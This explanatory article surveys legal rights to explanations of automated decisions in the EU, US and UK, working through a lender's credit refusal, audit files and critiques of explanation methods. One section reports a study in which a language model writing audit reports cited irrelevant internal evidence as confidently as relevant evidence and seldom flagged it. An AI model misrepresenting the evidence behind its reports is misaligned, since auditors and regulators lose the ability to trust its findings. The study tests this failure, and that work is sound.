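The Dutch data protection regulator has since fined Uber over similar decisions, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. The regulator found that Uber had broken the ban in Article 22 and had told drivers less about the automated decisions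 than Article 13 requires.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch regulator handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, states that the deactivations counted as automated decisions because no human took part in them. The Dutch regulator had already fined Uber 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and 290 million euros in 2024 for sending data outside the EU.

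Sterling (2026) reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the decision was made on 17 August 2026 and that the fine is the second largest under the GDPR. Uber told Sterling that the fine was disproportionate and that its policies include human reviews. The second point does not necessarily contradict the regulator, because the regulator accepts that Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by October 2026.

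### What the explanation has to contain

On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice addressed what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not afford it. When she asked how the agency had reached its result, it gave her information that didn't fit the refusal. Radtke notes that a high score, possibly an incorrect one, had led to a negative decision.

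The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to tell the customer more, and a court agreed that the agency's answer was inadequate. The authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then decided that the agency had already done enough. The customer challenged that decision, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach a specific result. It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. So a lender that uses a large neural network could not just send the applicant the network's weights. The invented lender's rule is a much shorter formula, and one could argue, consistently with the judgment, that it would be an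 intelligible explanation with the applicant's own figures filled in.

Radtke explains the Court's reasoning. Some language versions of Article 15 suggest that the information must cover how the system functions, while others suggest that it must be relevant to the person. The Court looked at the purpose of the right and concluded that people need relevant, specific information, partly because they cannot contest a decision they do not understand.

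The Court added in paragraph 62 that it could be sufficiently transparent to tell someone how far a variation in their personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

Radtke takes the remark to mean that Article 15 may require counterfactuals, but links this to the strange facts of the case. The wording supports a weaker reading, in which a company may use a counterfactual or another form of explanation that is equally clear. Under either reading, an explanation that described the system accurately but omitted the customer's data would fail. The Court did not say which counterfactual a company should choose when several are true.

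The agency had also relied on trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. It might examine the algorithm in private and give the person only a description. A national law cannot put trade secrets first in every case, as an Austrian provision had broadly done. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's personal data.

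An applicant who wants the lender's exact weights may therefore still not get them, but the lender cannot decide that on its own.

### The new right for borrowers

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 avoids the question of whether a human took part. Under Article 18(8), a borrower has a right to human intervention whenever the lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The lender must do three things on request:

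- explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- hear the borrower's own view;
- review both the assessment and the decision about the loan.

The lender must tell borrowers about this right. When it refuses an application, it must also tell the applicant without delay and, where applicable, disclose that the assessment used automated processing.

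Article 18(8) could easily be more useful to a refused applicant than the GDPR. If a loan officer made the final decision after reading the score, a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR would be weaker, but a claim under Article 18(8) would not. The lender itself has to explain the assessment, so the applicant doesn't have to work out whether an agency was responsible. The directive does not set a deadline for the explanation or prescribe a method such as Shapley values or counterfactuals.

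The directive covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. Member states had to pass national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. The directive takes effect through these laws, so the wording of the right may vary between countries. A borrower in a country that is late in passing its law generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private lender.

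### Documents under the AI Act

The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, also includes systems for hiring, education and law enforcement. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it, so a lender that builds and uses its own network has both sets of duties.

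Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation, mainly for the authorities, before putting the system on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's general logic, what it optimises for, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, and signed and dated test reports. For the invented lender, the documentation would include the weights, the cut-off of 4 and the reasons for choosing them.

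Under Article 13, the provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. They must also describe any technical ability the system has to provide information that explains its output. This is weaker than a duty to build in an explanation method, although the deployer must still be able to interpret the output.

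Besides documents, a market surveillance authority, which for banks is usually the financial supervisor, can request the source code if it needs the code to judge compliance and has exhausted other kinds of testing or found them insufficient. For most systems in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance, so the Act does not require the lender to hire an outside auditor before using the network.

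In 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the lack of technical standards as one reason for delaying the high-risk rules. Articles 11 and 13 will now apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The same delay applies to a separate duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is used to help make a decision about them.

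Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes two smaller changes that matter for audits. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to 150 million euros can write simplified technical documentation. The Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and a new Article 4a extends this permission to others. An auditor who wants to compare approval rates by ethnic group needs such data, but the new article does not oblige any company to make the comparison.

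The amended Act also strengthens the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Office can enter companies' premises, appoint outside auditors, and order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them. These powers cover systems on very large online platforms and most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on. The powers do not cover systems from financial institutions that are overseen by a financial supervisor, so the invented lender would probably deal with its national regulator.

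### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Act sets out its own right to an explanation in Article 86, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision affecting a person on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the person asks, the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

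This right appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, although the rest of the high-risk rules moved to December 2027. The amended Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX, under remedies. The amending regulation does not change Article 86 or the general starting date. An Austrian government guide, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), gave the same date before the amendments. Two law firms' summaries are also consistent with it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* advises that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their old dates, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* ties the new dates to Sections 1 to 3.

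A lender could still argue that nobody can use the right yet, but the argument is not very strong. It relies on Article 86 covering only "high-risk" systems, and on the postponement of Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. However, Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and the legislators could have given Article 86 its own date, as they did for several other articles.

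The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market or into service before the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to the system's operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every credit-scoring system in use today, since all of them came before December 2027. People could not use Article 86 against the deployers of these systems, even once it is in force.

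A court might avoid this result by holding that Article 111(2) only protects against having to rebuild old systems, so people could still demand an explanation. That reading seems more sensible, though it isn't the most natural one. The refused applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

Those laws take priority, because under Article 86(3) the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Radtke thinks that the GDPR and Article 86 cover nearly the same decisions, because almost every AI decision about a person involves personal data. This seems to understate a difference between Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which is tied mainly to decisions made solely by automated means, and Article 86, which requires only that the deployer based its decision on the system's output. If a manager rejects a job applicant after reading an AI ranking, the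 applicant might therefore have a claim only under Article 86. Radtke also expects Article 86 to be useful for explaining the system's role, for example where several AI systems contributed to one decision.

### Audits of large platforms

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), only very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its services create and disclosing the main parameters of its recommendation systems. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises.

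The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the platform has one month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules address some of the conflicts of interest, but the platform still chooses and pays its auditor.

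The audit covers the platform as a whole, so it does not explain why a particular user's post was removed. Article 17 requires hosting services to give users reasons for removing or restricting their content, and to say whether they used automated means.

### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American law entitles a refused credit applicant to a more definite but much narrower answer than the GDPR does. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, cover refusals by both people and machines. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to answer.

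The lender must give the principal reasons, and these must describe factors it actually considered or scored. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and says that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

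For scoring systems, the commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or just above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods suit a scorecard that awards points for each factor, but a lender using a neural network would first need an input attribution or something similar, because the network does not award points this way.

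The reasons listed in the letter can depend on which applicant the lender uses for comparison. Based on the Shapley values calculated earlier, a letter with two reasons would list missed payments and postcode if the lender compared the refused applicant with applicant A, who only just qualifies. If the lender used the reference applicant instead, the letter would list missed payments and income.

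In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules for many lenders, stated that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender cannot tick the closest item on a sample form if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. Both statements interpret duties already in the law and Regulation B.

If a lender relied on a credit report to refuse an application, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to give the applicant a notice naming the agency that supplied the report. The notice must include any credit score the lender used and the key factors that lowered it. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes.

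None of these notices shows whether a lender treats groups equally. Federal agencies have also become less willing to act on unequal outcomes alone. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to give such cases low priority, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed amending Regulation B to remove liability for unequal effects.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates outcomes more directly, but only for hiring and promotion. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bans the use of certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify candidates who live in the city.

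Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool produces a ratio of 0.5 must publish that figure, but the law does not require the employer to stop using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply. Fines under Local Law 144 are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer can decide that its tool doesn't qualify and publish nothing. In a 2024 study, a team led by Lucas Wright looked at 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it did not apply to them.

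Enforcement has been weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because candidates can hardly complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

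### Colorado and California

In 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI that covers lending, jobs, housing and other important decisions. As enacted, it requires a company that uses such a system to tell anyone it refuses the principal reasons, how much the system contributed to the decision, and what kinds of data it used and where they came from. The person can correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The law also requires impact assessments.

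The governor signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In December 2025, the president issued an order that criticised the law by name and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A lender should therefore check the current text and starting date before relying on the 2024 version.

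California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. Companies already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people before using the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. On request, a company must explain the technology's logic in enough detail for the person to understand how it processed their data and produced its output. The company must also describe the result and how it used the output. It normally has 45 days to reply and does not have to reveal trade secrets.

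Much of this will not apply to many lenders, because California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs financial companies. A borrower who is refused credit may still have to rely mainly on Regulation B.

Separate California rules on employment discrimination took effect in October 2025. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias. The rules give employers a reason to commission audits but do not require them.

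### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then loosened the rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies have been able to make significant decisions by purely automated means in most circumstances, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data. They must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as purely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

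People in the UK can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. Judgments of the EU's Court of Justice since 2021 do not bind UK courts, so the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings are only guidance there.

### Three kinds of duty

The table distinguishes between explanations to individuals, documents for deployers and regulators, and audits. The DSA's audits examine a platform's legal compliance, not only its outcomes.

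| Kind | Rule | Who owes it to whom | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation to an individual | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The company or credit agency that made the automated decision, to the person | On request, normally within one month | Concise account of how it used the person's data to reach the result |
| Explanation to an individual | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to borrower | On request, under national laws applying from 20 November 2026 | Clear explanation, with a chance to respond and a review |
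| Explanation to an individual | AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | On request, from 2 August 2026 on the face of the text | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Explanation to an individual | US Regulation B | Lender to applicant | Decision within 30 days; reasons with it or on request | Specific principal reasons, usually no more than four |
| Explanation to an individual | California privacy rules | Company to consumer | On request, by 1 January 2027 for existing uses | The logic, the result and how the company used the output |
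| Explanation to an individual | UK data protection law | Company to the person | After a significant automated decision, and on request | Information about the decision and its logic, with a chance to contest it |
| Documentation | AI Act, Article 11 | Provider to authorities | Before use, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | Technical file with design choices, data and test reports |
| Documentation | AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | With the system, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | Instructions for use, including accuracy and limits |
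| Audit of outcomes | New York City Local Law 144 | Employer to the public | Within the year before use | Published impact ratios from an independent auditor |
| Audit of compliance | DSA, Article 37 | Very large platform to regulators and the public | At least once a year | Independent auditor's report and opinion |

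## Turning audit findings into legal evidence and explanations

An auditor may know the lender's impact ratio, the refused applicant's Shapley values and which unit in the network caused the refusal, and still have nothing the applicant can use. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that, according to the EU Court of Justice's press release on its Austrian phone contract ruling, an explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces a similar test to Edwards and Veale, who argued in 2017 that even a correct attribution explains little to someone who cannot use it to dispute the decision or fix a mistake.

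### Which finding serves which legal task

| Finding | Legal task it can serve | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Group statistics | A bias audit, or the start of a discrimination claim | The cause of the gap, and the reason for any one refusal |
| Matched pairs | Proof that one input changed decisions | Whether the lender has a lawful reason to use that input |
| Input attribution | The principal reasons in an American refusal letter | Whether correcting the named input would change the decision |
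| Counterfactual explanation | An explanation under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive | Whether the recorded facts are right and the rule is fair |
| Visual display | Help for the lender's staff in reading scores and spotting faults | A test of any pattern the display suggests |
| Attribution graph | A hypothesis in a regulator's file on a language model | Confirmation by patching, and whatever pruning removed |
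| Steering test | Evidence for a regulator that a model responds to gender or race | A realistic pair of applications with the same effect |

An impact ratio of 0.75 could be enough to start a discrimination case against the lender, but not to decide it. EU law generally allows a rule that puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A court would therefore want to know whether the postcode rating predicts unpaid loans among people with the same income and payment record. None of the methods in the table can show this, because it depends on how borrowers behave and not on what the network computes.

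In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to match explanation methods to legal duties by rating ten common methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. SHAP and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, both got 5 for naming only inputs that influenced the output, while LIME got 2. For stability, meaning that similar people get similar explanations, SHAP got 4, and DiCE and LIME got 1. The researchers reached these ratings by judgement, revising first estimates from ChatGPT, and offer them as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance.

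A high general rating can still mislead in a particular case. If the lender's letter named income as a reason because of its Shapley value, the applicant might spend weeks correcting the income figure without changing the score.

### A letter to the refused applicant

The lender could send this letter:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer program made the decision, and no member of staff took part. Your score was −1, and we approve loans at 4 or above. The program used three facts: your income of 20,000 euros, two missed payments, and a risk rating of 2 for your postcode, where 1 is the lowest risk. Each missed payment cancels 20,000 euros of income, so the program counted none of yours. Your postcode then took off one point. You would have got the loan with no missed payments and either an income of 25,000 euros or a postcode rating of 1. With two missed payments and your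 present postcode, you would have needed an income of 65,000 euros. A clean payment record alone would have raised your score to 3, which is still too low. You can tell us if any of these facts is wrong, or if we should know something else, such as why you missed the payments. A loan officer who can change the decision will then review your case. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

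The applicant can follow every step in the letter and check the arithmetic. The letter leaves out Shapley values because they would mean little without a description of the reference applicant. It includes the sentence about a clean payment record so that the applicant does not assume such a record would have been enough.

The applicant can also use the letter to challenge the refusal by disputing the payment record, showing that the lender used an old address, offering new information, or arguing that a lender should not judge people by their postcode.

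The letter does less well against guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), these guidelines also call for a company to explain why it considers each kind of data relevant and how it built any profile it used. The letter leaves out who rates postcodes and why the rating matters. The lender should add a sentence on both and have evidence for it.

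A lender using a large neural network could keep the same format, but it would have no simple rule to put in the second paragraph. It would also have to confirm each "you would have got the loan" statement by running the changed application through the model.

Some readers will need more help than this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a person in India may be reading the explanation in a second language on a basic phone. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of how legal experts judge explanation methods, treats an explanation as legally valid only if people can understand it, because otherwise they cannot exercise their other rights.

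A reader who understands everything in the letter still cannot tell whether it is true, or whether the postcode rating affects one ethnic group more than others. Answering those questions requires a regulator with more evidence.

### The regulator's file

Loredan notes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* that users, engineers and regulators need different amounts of detail. In the lender's case, the file for the regulator could contain the following.

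| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision record | The applicant's inputs, score and decision, the time, and a hash of the network and cut-off in use |
| Audit claim | At most 1 decision in 100 may change when the postcode rating goes from 1 to 2; about 25 in 100 changed |
| Group results | Approval rates of 60 and 45 percent among 200 applicants per group; impact ratio 0.75, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.91 |
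| This applicant | The result for every combination of reset inputs, and the rule that chose the counterfactuals in the letter |
| Internal test | Giving h1 the reference applicant's value produces an approval; doing the same with h2 does not |
| Reasons for the inputs | The source of the postcode rating, and evidence that it predicts unpaid loans beyond what income and payment record predict |
| Human review | How many refused applicants asked for a review, and how many decisions changed |
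| Limits | No repayment data for refused applicants; the group results do not establish a cause |

With this file and access to the model, a regulator can repeat the calculations and catch a false letter. The postcode did not decide this applicant's case, but the audit result shows that many people with clean records lost their loans because of the postcode alone. The regulator can challenge this pattern, which the applicant could not see. It could order the lender to drop the rating even though this applicant would still be refused.

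The evidence for using postcodes at all is the part most likely to be weak. If the lender cannot supply any, the regulator can see the problem without further interpretability work.

A lender that rents its model may be unable to assemble the evidence needed to explain a decision. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that the organisation with the legal duty to explain often does not hold this evidence. The lender should secure access to logs and model versions in its contract, before anyone complains.

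### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

For a language model, the internal part of the file might contain hundreds of features, graphs and steering results, and the auditor might ask another language model to summarise them. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested what happens to reports written this way when the evidence changes.

Yoo took 60 passages from 11 documents on AI policy. For each passage, a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to write a report identifying the main issues and citing evidence. It did this under ten conditions, producing 600 reports. Only the evidence supplied with the passage and instructions changed between conditions.

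The "surface" evidence consisted of selected quotations and notes on the passage. The internal evidence described what happened inside a second small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. It included sparse autoencoder features, the words that intermediate layers pointed towards, and steering results. In a control condition, Yoo used internal evidence from a different passage without telling the report-writing model.

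Five reviewers helped write reference answers and score 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. Here are the average scores for the three main kinds of evidence.

| | Surface | Internal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.68 | 4.60 | 4.70 |
| Grounding (claims tied to the passage's text) | 4.52 | 3.25 | 4.50 |
| Usefulness to an auditor | 4.68 | 4.00 | 4.92 |
| Misuse of evidence (lower is better) | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.13 |

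Reports with internal evidence looked better supported, with about 10 citations each compared with 4 in reports with surface evidence, but their grounding was worse in 53 of the 60 cases. The combined package did best on usefulness, but it contained about seven times as many items as the surface package, so its variety may explain the gain.

The most worrying result came from the control, where the model cited irrelevant evidence almost as often as relevant evidence. In 39 of the 60 control reports, both correctness and misuse scored at least 4, so the conclusions were largely right but the internal citations did not support them. The model could still get the answer from the passage itself. Only 3 of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak.

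Both models are small and far less capable than current ones, and a stronger model might detect the mismatch. The task was also narrow, because the policy passage already contained the answer and internal evidence could add little. A lender's documents, by contrast, would not reveal that its model responds to gender. The comparison on misuse is a little unfair too, because internal evidence cannot be misused in a report that contains none.

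The control is still worth copying. Before relying on a machine-written report about the lender, an auditor could supply activations from another applicant and check whether the report identifies the mismatch. If it cites those activations with the same confidence, the auditor needs to check its other citations by hand.

### The charge of "regulatory fiction"

Some legal scholars doubt that technical explanations serve these rights at all. SmarterArticles reports that a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so. This is a blog's account, so it deserves some caution. But Sovrano and colleagues also describe a gap between research and law. Researchers usually define an explanation as an account of an algorithm, while in law explanations are meant to support accountability and human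 control.

More specifically, Górski accuses companies that give consumers technical explanations of creating a "regulatory fiction", in which they formally comply with the transparency rules but tell people nothing they can act on. Developers created the methods behind these explanations to debug and improve models, and the results confuse almost everyone else. In earlier studies, some of them Górski's own, lawyers saw texts in which a method such as LIME or SHAP had marked the words that mattered most to a classification. They were unsure what to make of the markings, because they were used to facts, evidence and arguments.

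The law is unclear about what companies should provide instead. According to Górski, before the 2025 judgment an adviser to the Court of Justice wanted both the general weights of the factors and the reasons for the individual result, while an Amsterdam appeal court asked only for the general weights. General weights can mislead, since a model may give income half the weight overall and still reject one person because of their credit history.

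Górski's solution is to ask for a justification. Philosophers of science distinguish between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the legal rules and an argument that connects them, not a description of which neurons fired. Górski thinks a refused borrower should get the same kind of justification, with reference to the law and the loan contract, and reads Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive as requiring it.

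A justification is easier to argue with than a list of weights, but it can be persuasive and still hide the cause of the decision. Suppose the lender's network gives a score of 3.4 to someone with an income of 22,000 euros, no missed payments and a postcode rating of 2, and refuses the loan. The lender could justify the refusal by the low income, and most people would find that reasonable. But with a postcode rating of 1, the same person would have scored 4.4 and got the loan.

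The Court of Justice requires an account of the principles the company actually applied, so a lender cannot rely on a good argument alone. Górski seems to accept part of this, since he lets companies use technical methods to uncover how a system works if a person then presents the results in a usable form. He also suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to catch invented facts. Yoo's control reports are a reason to test that idea carefully before using it on borrowers.

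### A right to an explanation that may be wrong

In *A Procedural Sedative*, Ljubiša Metikoš (2025) of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law argues that EU law provides a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation". Because the Court excluded technical details such as the formula, the company selects and writes the explanation, although it has an interest in not being held responsible. An outsider can hardly check the explanation without those details.

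Metikoš also expects the Court's procedure for trade secrets to cause delays, because the authorities that must weigh the competing interests are already overworked. In a related piece, *Dun & Bradstreet*, he calls the judgment a pyrrhic victory because it strengthens people's ability to contest AI decisions in some ways and weakens it in others.

Taken literally, the claim about accuracy goes too far, because a company that describes principles it did not apply has not given the explanation the Court requires. The criticism is much stronger as a point about enforcement, since a person who receives a false explanation usually cannot find out that it is false. Bordt and colleagues raised the same problem about explanations from companies whose interests oppose the recipient's.

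The word "sedative" refers to the danger that a pleasant explanation will calm people without helping them. There is some evidence that explanations calm people. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes research in which explaining how the AI reached its decisions increased trust in court rulings and reduced people's intention to appeal when they lost. Fewer appeals are good if the rulings were right. A better test would include some wrong rulings and check whether explanations discourage appeals against those too.

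For high-stakes cases, Metikoš prefers simple models that people can interpret directly, and hopes courts will read Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring them. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation listed by the same institute, argues that courts should prepare for challenges while an AI system is still in development, instead of treating explanation as a step after the decision. *An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic, calling explanation rights reassuring but misleading because legal and machine reasoning differ too deeply.

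The lender's simple approval rule would address much of Metikoš's criticism, but nobody has an equally short rule for a language model that reads long documents.

### The case for counterfactuals

Counterfactuals avoid several of these objections. Wachter and colleagues noted that the GDPR mentions "an explanation" only in a non-binding recital, which leaves its purpose unclear, so they designed counterfactuals around what people might want to do with an explanation. Huang and Grote (2026) describe the advantages in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. A company can generate counterfactuals cheaply for almost any model without revealing how it works. Under certain conditions, counterfactuals identify inputs that actually affected the outcome. They are also easy to understand, since people learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past could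 have gone differently.

Counterfactuals also address part of Metikoš's complaint, but only for someone with access to the model, who can expose a false counterfactual with a single query.

But Huang and Grote are fairly pessimistic about using counterfactuals to contest a decision. They distinguish recourse, which helps someone get a better decision next time, from contestability, which requires enough information to demand that the company revoke the old decision. A counterfactual is an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. If the lender had recorded another person's missed payments under the applicant's name, a letter that mentioned only an income of 65,000 euros would not help the applicant notice the mistake.

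They suggest letting people submit a limited number of their own counterfactuals to the model. The refused applicant could then ask what their score would be with a clean payment record and learn that it would be 3. The limit matters because a few dozen scores would be enough to copy the lender's network. Applicants could pool their queries, so the lender might return only the decision.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

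In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should lead a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They assume the lender wants to approve people who will repay, and accepts a certain level of risk because it cannot know who will. A decision is then wrong if it differs from what the person's true data would warrant at that level of risk.

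They prove that a counterfactual or LIME result does not establish such an error, even when it conflicts with a correct intuition. For example, a lender might refuse an applicant who earns 24,900 euros and approve one who earns 25,000, when both have clean records and a postcode rating of 2. If people this similar should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. A surprising LIME result is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model's estimate is inaccurate for someone with data similar to the applicant's.

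Freiesleben and colleagues identify three better kinds of evidence. The simplest is incorrect data. If the refused applicant proves that the missed payments were someone else's, the score rises to 3 and the lender can still refuse. If the applicant also proves that the lender used an old address, and the new postcode has a rating of 1, the score rises to 4 and the refusal should not stand. To find out whether corrections would change the decision, the applicant needs to know what data the lender used and be able to try corrected values.

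The second kind comes from other models. Suppose the lender trains ten networks by the same process, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and all ten predict about equally well. Seven refuse the applicant and three approve. Whichever answer is right, at least three of the ten networks are wrong, so the process has an error rate of at least about 30 percent for this applicant. This is a good reason for a human to review the case, but it does not prove that the refusal was wrong, since the seven could be right.

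The last kind is relevant information that the model never received, such as proof that the applicant missed both payments while in hospital. Extra information never makes an ideal model less accurate on average, so a lender that wants accurate decisions has a reason to consider it. But there may be no data on how often people in that situation repay, in which case the lender and the applicant will have to negotiate.

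Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports access to all this. It gives people the right to express their view, which could include new evidence, and under one of its recitals, companies should correct inaccuracies and minimise errors. The right to submit new evidence follows naturally from the text. The argument for a right to results from alternative models is weaker, because recitals are not binding and no judgment described so far requires a company to train extra models. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that training them could be expensive.

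Their framework also deliberately leaves out discrimination. If people in poor postcodes do repay less often, a refusal based on postcode can be correct by the lender's standards and still be unlawful. The applicant would then need the group results and the postcode evidence from the regulator's file.

### What technical standards specify

Technical standards could settle some of these questions in advance, but most standards on explanation describe aims and methods without setting a pass mark.

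The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, the intended audience should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. The third principle covers the accuracy that Metikoš finds missing from EU law, but NIST's principles are voluntary and do not define how accurate an explanation must be.

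The 2022 international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. A later technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, describes approaches to explainability for different audiences. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and a company can get a certificate for meeting them. The certificate covers the company's processes, so it would not show that the lender's letter to this applicant was true.

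IEEE 7001, a 2021 transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, comes closer to something an auditor can test. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. At higher levels, users can ask why the system just did something and what it would do in another situation. The second question is close to the queries that Huang and Grote propose. The standard was written for autonomous systems generally, so a lender would have to decide which level suits a credit decision.

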